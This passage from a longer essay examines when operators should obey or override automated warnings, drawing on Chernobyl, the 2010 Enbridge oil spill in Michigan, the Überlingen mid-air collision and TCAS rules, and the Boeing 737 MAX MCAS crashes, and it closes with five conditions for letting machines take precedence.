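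There may also have been warnings in ordinary operation. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test programme, defended the crew in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). He wrote that operators had occasionally seen alarms for high and fast-rising power just after an emergency shutdown. They dismissed these alarms as spurious because they could not explain them. Volkov separately complained that the power ministry had paid too little attention to such signals and had not demanded thorough investigations.

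Nobody had found a fault in the alarms, although suspecting one was natural because inserting control rods is supposed to reduce a reactor's power. The power recorder showed no surge, but Dyatlov explains that its sensors were too slow to catch one, so its reading was not evidence that the alarms were false.

It is still uncertain how much the rods contributed to the explosion. Three Soviet computer models put the peak in power at 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the operator pressed the button. The slowing pumps could also have increased the amount of steam. But Shteynberg's commission found no rise in power before the button was pressed, and the IAEA's advisers called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". They added that it did not really matter whether the rods were the final cause, because a reactor with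 this fault could have exploded in the same way at another time.

### Running at 200 MW

At 00:28 the crew were switching from one automatic power control system to another when power fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW. The IAEA's advisers called this an operator error in 1986, but by 1992 they thought the equipment might have failed. The crew withdrew control rods to compensate for xenon and brought the power back up, but only to 200 MW.

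At that level, the water entering the core was only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small increase in power could produce a large amount of steam. The local control system, which used detectors inside the core, operated only above 10 per cent of full power, or 320 MW. Below that, the operators relied on detectors outside the core, which could not show how power was distributed within it. The commission described this as operating "blindly". Operators managed it when starting up a reactor free of xenon, but had little or no experience with one full of unevenly distributed xenon.

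The commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 MW, although nobody had tested this. The fall in power also led to the shortage of rods, because the crew withdrew rods to raise the power again.

### What the first investigators read back into the night

The operator did not know that too few rods were in the core when he went ahead with the test. The IAEA's 1986 report says that a computer printout had just shown this, and faults him for continuing. The computer had saved the necessary data on magnetic tape, but nobody calculated the margin from it until after the accident, when engineers did so at another power station.

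The advisers made a similar mistake about the power level. The 1986 report says that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 MW. This claim came from oral statements by the Soviet experts, but Soviet authorities introduced such a rule only after the accident. In 1992 the advisers corrected the error and said that there should have been a ban.

According to the first report, from 1986, the operator should have shut down the reactor as soon as he saw the printout. But if the rods caused the explosion, an emergency shutdown at that moment would probably have caused it about a minute earlier. Neither the advisers nor the crew knew this in 1986. The operators had good reason to think that the shutdown button would make the reactor safe, so it is unfair to blame them for assuming that they could stop at any time.

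Outcome bias also made permitted steps look reckless. The first report criticised the crew for running eight main pumps instead of the usual six. No document prohibited running eight, although the flow through some pumps did exceed a limit. Shteynberg's commission thought the extra pumps had, if anything, hindered the power surge.

Some of these errors came from missing information rather than hindsight. The Soviet delegation had not told the meeting about the rods, so the advisers had little reason to question whether a shutdown would work.

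### Carrying on after the plan had failed

The crew's decision to continue is harder to excuse, even judged only on what they knew. They knew that the programme called for at least 700 MW and that the reactor was at 200. They also knew they had to shut it down if the margin fell to 15 rods, and they probably realised that the margin was falling as they withdrew rods to compensate for the xenon. They had already run the reactor below this limit for several hours on 25 April, although the computer's figure was unreliable then because it left out 12 rods.

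The procedures did not say what to do when the computer could not give a reliable margin. But the crew had a rule that required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell below a set limit, and they had reason to think it was falling. Without a current reading, they should have assumed that the margin might already be too low.

The operators' best opportunity to stop came at 00:28, when the reactor had almost shut itself down. They could have left the remaining rods in place and let the xenon complete the shutdown. The rules were unclear about whether they could raise the power again. They could continue after a partial reduction, but restarting after a complete shutdown from low power required a margin of 30 rods, which they did not have. The procedures defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power without saying which measurement to use. One instrument showed zero for about five minutes, while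 another showed about 30 MW.

Stopping would have lost very little electricity, because the reactor was about to close for maintenance anyway, but it would have postponed the test again. The commission blamed a system of bonuses and penalties that rewarded production over safety, and a habit of achieving the set goal no matter what.

By 01:23, most of what the crew was doing was permitted, or at least not prohibited. The chief engineer had approved isolating the emergency cooling, the procedures called for blocking the turbine trip, the test programme called for eight pumps, and no rule set a minimum power. But the approvals for the test were based on a reactor running at 700 MW or more. Nobody had examined whether these steps were safe together at 200 MW, with so few control rods in the core and so much xenon.

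### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov rejects this criticism. He says he had chosen 700 MW for a reason unrelated to safety. The original plan was to check the steam safety valves before the turbine test, and that check needed a lot of steam. When power fell, he decided 200 MW was enough for the turbine test. The regulations permitted that level, and he denies that the crew were unable to go higher.

He also argues that the crew could not have recognised the danger. The reactor, he says, broke more than 30 of the design rules that applied to it and was in the state of an atomic bomb, yet no signal warned the crew. He asks how the staff were supposed to find out, "by smell, or touch?" He says an operator pressed the shutdown button calmly because the test was over, and that the explosion would have happened even if the crew had cancelled the test at the last moment.

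He accepts some blame for the missing rods but considers their effect small. The crew were allowed to go down to 15 rods and went to 8, so they were responsible for seven. He cites a published estimate that 25 rods changed the effect of steam on reactivity by 0.5 percentage points, and calculates from it that seven rods added 0.14 points to an effect that was already 2.5 to 3 per cent.

This is a good answer to the charge that the crew had made the reactor dangerously sensitive to steam, but it does not address the shutdown, where the difference between 15 rods and 7 could determine whether the reaction slowed or sped up in the first seconds. Dyatlov replies that this was the designers' fault, since properly built rods would never speed up a reaction. He is right, and the operators could not have known how much the difference mattered, but they did know that the rule required them to shut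 down the reactor at 15 rods.

The IAEA's advisers had answered similar arguments in 1992. They accepted that no rule forbade 200 MW, but pointed out that the staff had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, without stopping to think. When a test cannot go as planned, they wrote, it should stop while people evaluate any changes. They saw the crew's behaviour as part of a poor "safety culture", a term they had coined after the accident for the attitudes and practices that put safety first. They also criticised the reactor's designers and regulators, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the fault in the rods for so long without correcting it.

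Dyatlov's explanation of the 700 MW figure supports the advisers. If he chose it because of some valves, nobody had worked out which power levels were safe for the test. He had no analysis showing that 700 MW was necessary or that 200 MW was enough. The lack of a rule against low power was weak evidence that it was safe, because the people who wrote the rules had not studied the reactor at low power.

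After the accident, Soviet authorities redesigned the rods, put a display of the margin in the control room and raised the minimum from 15 rods to 30. They also prohibited staff from bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was running, and introduced a two-key system for disabling it so that one person could not do it alone. A second key would not have kept the emergency cooling connected, because the chief engineer had already approved disconnecting it. His approval needed a time limit and a minimum power, so that it would have lapsed when the grid controller delayed the test or when the reactor fell to 30 MW.

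## The Michigan oil pipeline, 2010: a true leak alarm explained away

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms went off within seconds in the control room of its owner, Enbridge, in Edmonton, Canada. The staff attributed the alarms to a harmless gap in the oil and restarted the pumps twice. They learned of the break more than 17 hours later, when an employee of a local gas utility called to report oil in a creek.

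About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of crude oil escaped, 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

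Enbridge had a ten-minute limit on running a pipeline in an unexplained condition, whereas the approval for isolating the emergency cooling at Chernobyl had no time limit. But during the first restart, the Enbridge staff pumped for about an hour.

### What the leak alarm measured

Line 6B carried oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. In principle, a leak in such a line can be found by comparing the oil that goes in with the oil that comes out. Enbridge's software, the Material Balance System, did this with a computer model of the pipe. The software used live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate what the flow should be, then compared the result with the flow meters. If the difference was too large, the operator received a five-minute, 20-minute or two-hour alarm. The five-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks.

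The model assumed that liquid filled the pipe. If the pressure falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. This usually happens where the pipe climbs or where oil has drained away. When pumping resumes, oil has to fill the gap first, so less comes out than goes in even without a leak. Operators close the gap by raising the pressure until the vapour becomes liquid again.

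A rupture also lowers the pressure and leaves a void in the pipe, which the software would show as column separation. The staff in Edmonton treated column separation and a leak as alternatives, but a leak could have caused the separation.

### From the rupture to the telephone call

The pipe burst at 5.58 p.m., as the operator was stopping the last pumps to begin a planned ten-hour shutdown. The pumping station at Marshall, just upstream of the break, stopped automatically, and the operator received three alarms about it almost at once. By 6.03 the operator had also received a five-minute leak alarm. Two minutes later the analyst responsible for the leak software told the operator that column separation had caused the leak alarm.

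The leak alarm soon cleared, and the operators stopped worrying. But the alarm depended on the flow of oil, which stops when a line shuts down, so it would have cleared whether or not the pipe had a hole in it. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night. Because the pumps were off until morning, the staff had ten hours to investigate with very little disruption.

A new shift started the line at 4.04 a.m., and leak alarms returned within minutes. A second analyst again blamed column separation. At about 4.24 the operator reported still almost no pressure downstream of Marshall, and the analyst and a shift lead told him to keep pumping. He told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." They stopped the pumps at about 5.03.

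At 6.35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor. The supervisor saw two choices, "either consider it a leak, or try it again", according to the transcript in the NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012). They tried again at 7.20 and gave up after about half an hour.

The third shift was considering another attempt when the gas utility's employee called at 11.17. A minute later, Enbridge closed valves on both sides of the break.

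### The observation that could have decided it

A leak and a harmless gap were about equally likely to set off the alarm, so it could not distinguish between them. Pumping oil into the line could show which had occurred. Oil would fill a gap, and then the pressure would rise and oil would reach the far end. But oil would keep escaping through a split more than six feet long, so the pressure would stay low however much was pumped in.

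Enbridge's procedures already contained this test. Staff had to treat a leak as confirmed if the amounts going in and coming out differed by more than 10 per cent, or if there was an imbalance without a matching rise in pressure. By 5 a.m. the line met both conditions. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start, nearly an hour earlier. The pressure leaving Marshall had never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch.

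Low pressure in the first few minutes would have meant little, since a large gap takes time to fill. One of the shift leads had therefore estimated that filling it should take about 20 minutes. This was a useful test, because the pressure should have recovered by then if the explanation was right. When it had not, the staff correctly stopped the pumps. But then they concluded that the gap was unusually severe, when they should have begun to doubt that a gap was the whole explanation.

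Suppose that only one such alarm in 1,000 comes from a leak, and that nearly every rupture, but only one harmless gap in 50, would leave the pressure near zero and most of the oil missing after an hour of pumping. The probability of a leak then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The pressure and the missing oil count as one piece of evidence because an unusually large gap could explain both. If keeping the line shut for an inspection cost $1 million, and pumping into a broken pipe again cost $100 million, an inspection was worthwhile at any probability above about 1 per cent. The second restart was therefore a mistake even on these assumptions, which favour the harmless explanation.

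### How the explanation survived each failure

The staff found a reason for each new piece of evidence against column separation.

| What they saw | How they explained it |
|---|---|
| Leak alarms during the shutdown | Column separation |
| No pressure after the first restart | The line had drained more than usual |
| Most of the oil missing after an hour | The oil was filling a severe gap |
| No pressure after the second restart | The pumps were too weak to close the gap |
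| A sudden pressure drop in the previous evening's records | A computer or instrument fault |

Several of these reasons had some basis. The pumping station at Niles, upstream of Marshall, was out of service because an inspection device was in the pipe, which reduced the available pumping power. The closed valves there had also caused errors in the leak software. But the staff never decided what result would make them give up the explanation. According to the NTSB's control-room report, the shift lead asked why the gap had not closed when they had pumped in far more oil than they thought had drained out. The analyst answered that the extra oil was packing into the line.

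The analyst also called the alarms "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. That was a reason to give the alarms less weight, but it was not evidence that the pipe was intact. The pressure and the missing oil both still suggested a leak.

They could also have tested the explanation against the line's history and the terrain. The second analyst said column separation accounted for three of every five calls he received in a typical shift, but those calls came from Enbridge's whole network. Line 6B had produced only three such alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall. The ground there was fairly flat, rising at most 100 feet before the next station.

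The pressure records would have helped even more. The night shift looked back only as far as its own first restart, but an operator on the next shift checked the previous evening's data and saw that the pressure at Marshall had collapsed during the shutdown. Oil draining away over the following ten hours could not have caused that earlier drop.

### What each shift told the next

Enbridge required staff to exchange certain information at a shift change but did not require a written record. At the first change, the night operator learned about the planned restart and the closed station at Niles, so he expected a difficult start. He said nobody told him about the alarms, but the operator he replaced said he had mentioned the leak alarms. One of the night shift leads said he had not heard about the alarm or the shutdown.

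The next morning, just before he went home, the night operator told the Sarnia operator that "it looks like a leak" and that something felt wrong. The Sarnia operator had already raised the possibility of a leak with the shift leads and the analyst, who had dismissed it. But the incoming shift leads heard about a presumed column separation. The first analyst and the supervisor who had approved the second restart were also back on duty, and both had already accepted that explanation.

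The new operator still questioned the missing oil. His check of the records prompted a shift lead to ask the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager was not convinced. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that people would notice and smell a rupture. He agreed to a third restart.

Residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9.25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a natural gas leak and found none, and dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already investigated. Nobody had called Enbridge, but this was weak evidence that there was no leak, because someone would have had to smell the oil, connect it with a buried pipeline and know whom to call. In a 2009 survey, only 23 per cent of people living near pipelines called themselves very well informed about them.

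An electrician at Marshall also told the staff that he had walked around the pumping station and found no oil, according to the NTSB's control-room report. But the break was 0.6 miles downstream, so he would probably have found none there whether or not the pipeline was leaking.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge adopted its time limit after an almost identical mistake. In March 1991 one of its pipelines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Afterwards the company told its operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

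The limit let operators stop a leak without first identifying it. If they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes, they had to shut down, close the valves and have field staff look for a leak. They could restart only if the field staff found none and the supervisor on call gave permission. At the rate the operator reported on 26 July, ten minutes of pumping would have put about 66,000 gallons into the broken pipe, less than a tenth of what the two restarts put in.

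The night shift got around the ten-minute limit by using a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent to staff for comment in May. The draft applied to "known" column separation and started the ten minutes only after the estimated time to fill the gap had passed. This was reasonable, since a line that has lost a lot of oil may take longer than ten minutes to fill. An operator had used the draft successfully on a line that staff had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so they knew where the oil had gone. On Line 6B, column separation was only a guess, and the draft gave staff more time to act on that guess.

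Calling the alarm "false" removed another safeguard, because Enbridge's procedure required approval to restart a line only after a valid leak alarm. The supervisor approved the second restart even though this wasn't required, relying on the analyst's explanation. Nobody inspected the line first.

### The control room's habits

Other shifts had exceeded the ten-minute limit before the night shift did. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to it, because pumping for longer often did close a gap. The NTSB called this a "culture of deviance", borrowing from research on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers gradually came to accept breaches of their own requirements. Enbridge's managers believed that the rule would keep any spill small, and the company's emergency plan assumed that staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight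 minutes.

Staff also disagreed about who should decide whether there was a leak. The operators expected the analyst to tell them whether an alarm was valid. Under their flowchart, the analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision to the operator. The second analyst later said it had been the operator's job to examine the pressures. In practice, the analyst led the team without the authority to do so, and the supervisor deferred to him.

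Training had not prepared them for this. Operators practised responding to leaks on a simulator that did not produce the leak software's alarms, and analysts, operators and shift leads did not train together. Few of the people involved had experienced a real rupture.

Deborah Hersman, the NTSB's chairman, compared the staff to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films, according to Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012). Her agency was more sympathetic on one point in its report, calling it "natural" to assume column separation because ruptures were so rare and leak alarms so common when lines started or stopped.

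That is a fair defence of the first few minutes, when the alarms coincided with a planned shutdown. It is weaker for leaving the zero pressure unexplained overnight, and it does not excuse the second restart. By then the staff had the evidence that their own procedures defined as a confirmed leak, and two of them had said it might be one.

### What Enbridge changed

Enbridge re-emphasised the ten-minute rule and prohibited staff from overriding approved procedures. It added technical specialists to the control room, introduced procedures for documenting shift handovers, and gave on-call managers specific questions to ask. It also installed more flow meters on Line 6B, which divided the line into shorter sections and made the leak software more accurate. Enbridge's semi-annual report (2018) shows that by then the company was reporting leak alarms on its US network under a consent decree, a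 court-approved settlement, and that an independent party was verifying its compliance.

Analysts now had to say only whether an alarm was valid, and no longer proposed causes or solutions. This stopped them from leading the team by default, but it kept the choice between valid and invalid that had misled the staff in 2010. An analyst whose software cannot handle column separation does not know whether there is a leak. The old flowchart at least let the analyst say so, and under the ten-minute rule that answer would have been enough to keep the pumps off.

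## Collision warnings in aircraft: when pilots should obey the machine

Pilots on a collision course may have half a minute to act on a warning, whereas the Enbridge staff had a whole night to check their leak alarm. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A warning system on each aircraft had detected the danger in time and issued instructions that would have kept them apart. One crew followed its system's instruction, but the other followed an air traffic controller who had ordered the opposite of what its system instructed.

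Pilots must now obey the collision warning system even if a controller contradicts it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show why the same rule would be wrong for some other automatic systems.

### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board computer that needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders (radio units that answer automatically) send back their altitude. TCAS uses the reply time to work out another aircraft's distance, and its antenna to work out the direction. It then calculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. It repeats this calculation every second, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident investigators' account of the collision.

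At high altitude, pilots hear a "traffic" alert about 48 seconds before the closest approach, which gives them time to look for the other aircraft. If there is still a risk of collision at about 35 seconds, TCAS issues an instruction called a resolution advisory. When TCAS issued one near Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left about 36 seconds.

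The instructions concern only vertical movement. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, normally at 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) a minute. The designers assume they will begin within five seconds. When the danger is over, the pilots hear "clear of conflict" and return to the altitude the controller gave them.

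### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, and their paths crossed at right angles. The Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing 757 was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels, with two pilots aboard.

The controller in Zurich was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and trying to phone an airport about a late arrival. Maintenance work had disconnected the main telephone system and removed the on-screen conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning on their own system and tried eleven times to phone him.

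| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend; its crew hear "climb" and the Boeing's crew hear "descend" |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says "It says climb"; the captain answers "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
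| 22 | The Boeing's crew hear "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew hear "increase climb"; the controller's radar picture first shows the Boeing descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the late arrival. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report, partly because another pilot was calling him on a second frequency.

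### Why the Tupolev's captain trusted the controller

The captain, an instructor supervising another pilot, had good reasons to follow the controller. The aircraft's flight manual described obeying controllers and keeping a lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a TCAS "climb" instruction as a recommendation. TCAS was described in its manufacturer's guide as a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets global standards, let pilots use their best judgement.

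The controller had also mentioned the crossing traffic, so the crew knew he had seen the danger. He spoke first, and the crew were beginning to descend just as TCAS told them to climb. BFU investigators believe that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not already given them an order. Descending would also have felt natural to a Russian crew, because Russia's rules of the air required a pilot to descend on seeing another aircraft at the same level on the left, where the Boeing was. However, German rules applied in that airspace.

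But the same flight manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction. It did not explain how to follow this rule while giving priority to the controller. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but had never practised using it in a simulator. Between them, the two pilots at the controls had made only 16 flights outside Russia that year in aircraft with TCAS, and they had never received a real instruction from it.

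The captain's first decision was therefore reasonable on the guidance he had, though the ban on opposite manoeuvres should have made him hesitate. In the next half-minute there were signs that he was wrong. The navigator said the other aircraft would pass beneath them, which was a reason to stop descending. The Boeing crew announced their descent on the frequency the Tupolev crew were using, but the start of the message was garbled and nobody in the Tupolev reacted. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the "climb" instruction twice.

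The controller made things worse by reporting the Boeing on the wrong side. The captain searched to the right while the copilot could see the Boeing on the left. Even a clear view would have helped little, because at night neither crew could judge the other plane's height or path until the last few seconds.

### An instruction that depends on the other crew

The Tupolev's descent would have taken it safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The descent became fatal because the Boeing's crew also had an instruction to descend and obeyed it promptly.

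Unlike most overrides in the earlier cases, disobeying TCAS has an effect that depends on what someone else does. TCAS coordinates its instructions, so a pilot who hears "climb" can infer that the other crew, if it has TCAS, is probably hearing "descend". Descending would then take both aircraft in the same direction, so doing nothing is safer. At the descent rate TCAS first required, the Boeing would have been roughly 700 feet lower by the time the paths crossed, enough to miss a Tupolev that stayed level.

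The captain may not have known that the instructions were paired. BFU investigators list this as one possible reason for his decision, along with high expectations of the controller and doubts about whether TCAS entitled him to disobey. They could not determine which reason applied, but said his decision was understandable from his point of view.

The need for coordination means that both crews should take their orders from the same source, but that source doesn't have to be the machine. It could be a controller who sees both aircraft and speaks to both crews in time. In the last half-minute, TCAS is the better source because its data are at most about a second old, while the controller's could be 12 seconds old. The controller's first order also took nearly eight seconds to transmit. A question and an answer, each as long as that order, would have used up almost half the time between the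 TCAS instruction and the collision.

Obeying a false instruction also does very little harm. The pilot changes altitude gently, with a force of about a quarter of normal gravity, and returns to the original altitude about a minute later. If a needless manoeuvre did one ten-thousandth as much harm as a collision, pilots should obey whenever the probability of a collision is above about 1 in 10,000.

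### A near miss over Japan

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided in the same way. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu, the crew of a Boeing 747 kept descending as a controller had ordered, although TCAS had instructed them to climb. The crew of a DC-10 also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The aircraft came within 10 metres of each other, according to Fullbrook (2002), though other accounts put the vertical gap at 20 to 60 metres. The 747 had 427 people on board. Its crew avoided the collision with a last-moment manoeuvre, but 100 people were injured, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

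In their interim report that June, Japanese investigators blamed confused communication and manoeuvres that contradicted the automatic warning, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near-collision report released* (2001). They recommended reviewing how pilots and controllers communicate, considering ways to train controllers, and studying how pilots react to collision warnings. None of these steps established which order pilots should obey. In July 2002, after the Überlingen collision, the investigators called for international rules to give the automated instruction precedence, Fullbrook reported. As with Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, an earlier crew had survived the same mistake, but the lesson had not reached the people who needed it.

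### A clearer rule and better software

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said before, during or after the instruction. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a website for pilots. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) says pilots must comply immediately, even if this contradicts air traffic control.

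The rule that pilots should obey collision warnings has exceptions. The German investigators accepted that a pilot might refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and the Tupolev's manual gave priority to the ground-proximity alarm. But the investigators recommended that pilots never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one the warning gives. A pilot with a good reason not to climb still can't assume that descending is safe.

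Under a matching rule, controllers were not to interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it, but they might not have received that report. At Überlingen the Boeing's report came 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, because its captain was briefly alone at the controls and the frequency was then busy. The BFU therefore recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' screens.

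Engineers also changed the software to cope better when a crew disobeyed. TCAS could already reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were then more than 100 feet apart. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed at almost the same altitude as they descended, so they never met this condition. Instead, the Boeing's crew heard "increase descent" while the Tupolev was also descending.

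Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. In a simulation, it reversed the instructions in time, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order. A revised proposal followed in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) helped test it in simulations. Standards bodies did not approve the resulting version until 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. It is now mandatory in European airspace.

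### How often pilots obey

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, checked compliance using radar recordings that covered nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. In their summary of the results, *What's Going On Up There?*, they reported that pilots followed only 38 per cent of instructions. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an instruction, but pilots were still flying almost a third of instructions incorrectly.

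Some of these failures were much more dangerous than others. In 34 per cent of cases, the aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the one instructed, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA). That figure covers all instructions, including those to climb or descend more slowly. For "climb" and "descend" alone, 22 per cent of reactions were in the opposite direction, and about half of pilots did not achieve the required rate, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal.

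These figures still favour obeying the warning, even though the other crew may not follow its own. A pilot told to climb is in most danger if the other aircraft climbs too. If at most 22 per cent of crews react that way, climbing is still much safer than descending, because most crews will be going down, even if slowly.

Eurocontrol acknowledged that radar data could not show directly how much safety suffered, and the researchers did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 per cent of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* found that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying with TCAS set to give traffic alerts only, so their crews would get no instruction to obey.

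### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the crews needed to override the machine. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.

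There were two such sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric switches but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which a faulty left-hand sensor activated it.

On the first flight, operated by Lion Air in Indonesia in October 2018, the captain noticed the stabiliser moving repeatedly and turned off two switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he turned them on again, the problem came back almost at once, so he turned them off and left them off. This was an excellent test because it showed that the electrical system was causing the movement, and he could turn the switches off again in a second. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

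The next crew to fly the aircraft did not use the switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered nearly every movement before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered new instructions for pilots, which described the effects of a faulty sensor and required them to leave the switches off.

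Four months later an Ethiopian Airlines crew did turn off the switches that stopped MCAS, but the nose still tended to drop and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. Turning off the switches had also disconnected the electric control that could most easily reverse MCAS's effect. About half a minute before impact, the pilots seem to have turned the power back on, because the flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

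The right-hand sensor disagreed with the left on all three flights, by about 59 degrees in Ethiopia. Comparing the two could not have shown which was wrong, but the disagreement would have been a reason to keep MCAS from acting. The pilots' other warnings were little help because the faulty sensor also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude and made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns that the nose is too high. A pilot looking for independent evidence could have taken the shaking as confirmation that the nose needed to come down.

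Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate a faulty sensor and the alarms it would set off. The NTSB found that the tests therefore did not show how the combined alarms could affect pilots' responses. Its investigators relied on preliminary accident reports and, according to the agency's press release, did not analyse the pilots' actions, so their evidence is stronger on the gap in Boeing's tests than on why each crew acted as it did.

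### When a machine should have precedence

These cases suggest five conditions for letting an automated system overrule people.

| Condition | TCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| It has better evidence than people can get in time | Yes, it updates every second and coordinates with the other aircraft | No, it relied on one sensor even when the other disagreed |
| Checking first would take too long | Yes, a crew has about 35 seconds | No, a computer could have compared the sensors at once |
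| A mistaken action does little harm and people can soon undo it | Usually | No, it repeatedly pushed the nose down soon after take-off |
| People can recognise a fault and stop the machine | Partly, since pilots fly the manoeuvre but may not spot bad data | Only with difficulty |
| Designers have tested it with realistic faults, and users know the rule and have practised it | Not fully in 2002, and training is still uneven | No |

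The first three conditions matter most for deciding whether to obey at once. When an AI reviewer flags a prescription, the doctor can usually take a minute to recheck it, so the second condition would seldom apply. The last two determine whether people can safely follow the rule in practice. TCAS met the first three in 2002, but contradictory manuals and poor training gave one crew reason to believe that the controller's instructions took priority.

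TCAS does not fully meet the conditions. An aircraft normally carries only one unit, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. It also relies on the altitudes other aircraft report, so a wrong altitude could produce a wrong instruction, and the pilots might have no way to tell. Giving TCAS precedence is still justified because pilots would rarely have better information and disobeying a correct instruction is very dangerous.

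Airbus has equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the TCAS manoeuvre automatically, partly because pilots might react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*. This should improve compliance, but it makes the fourth condition more important. To override an automatic manoeuvre, a pilot has to notice it, disconnect the system and still be able to control the aircraft, rather than just refuse to follow a spoken instruction.

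## Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

The famous overrides described so far are a poor guide to how often overriding works. Suppose operators across an industry dismiss 100,000 warnings in a year. Only 100 of the warnings are real, and two of those end in disaster. Someone who read only the inquiries would see two bad overrides, even though 99.9 per cent of the dismissals were correct. But that rate doesn't show good judgement either, because operators could match it by dismissing every warning without looking.

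To learn whether people improve on a machine, researchers need many ordinary decisions and an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had followed the machine. American bail courts and child-abuse hotlines have provided such data. Judges and hotline screeners see a computer-generated risk score, and a high score acts as a warning. They can override the score in either direction, for example by releasing a defendant with a high score or detaining one with a low score.

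### Bail decisions in one city

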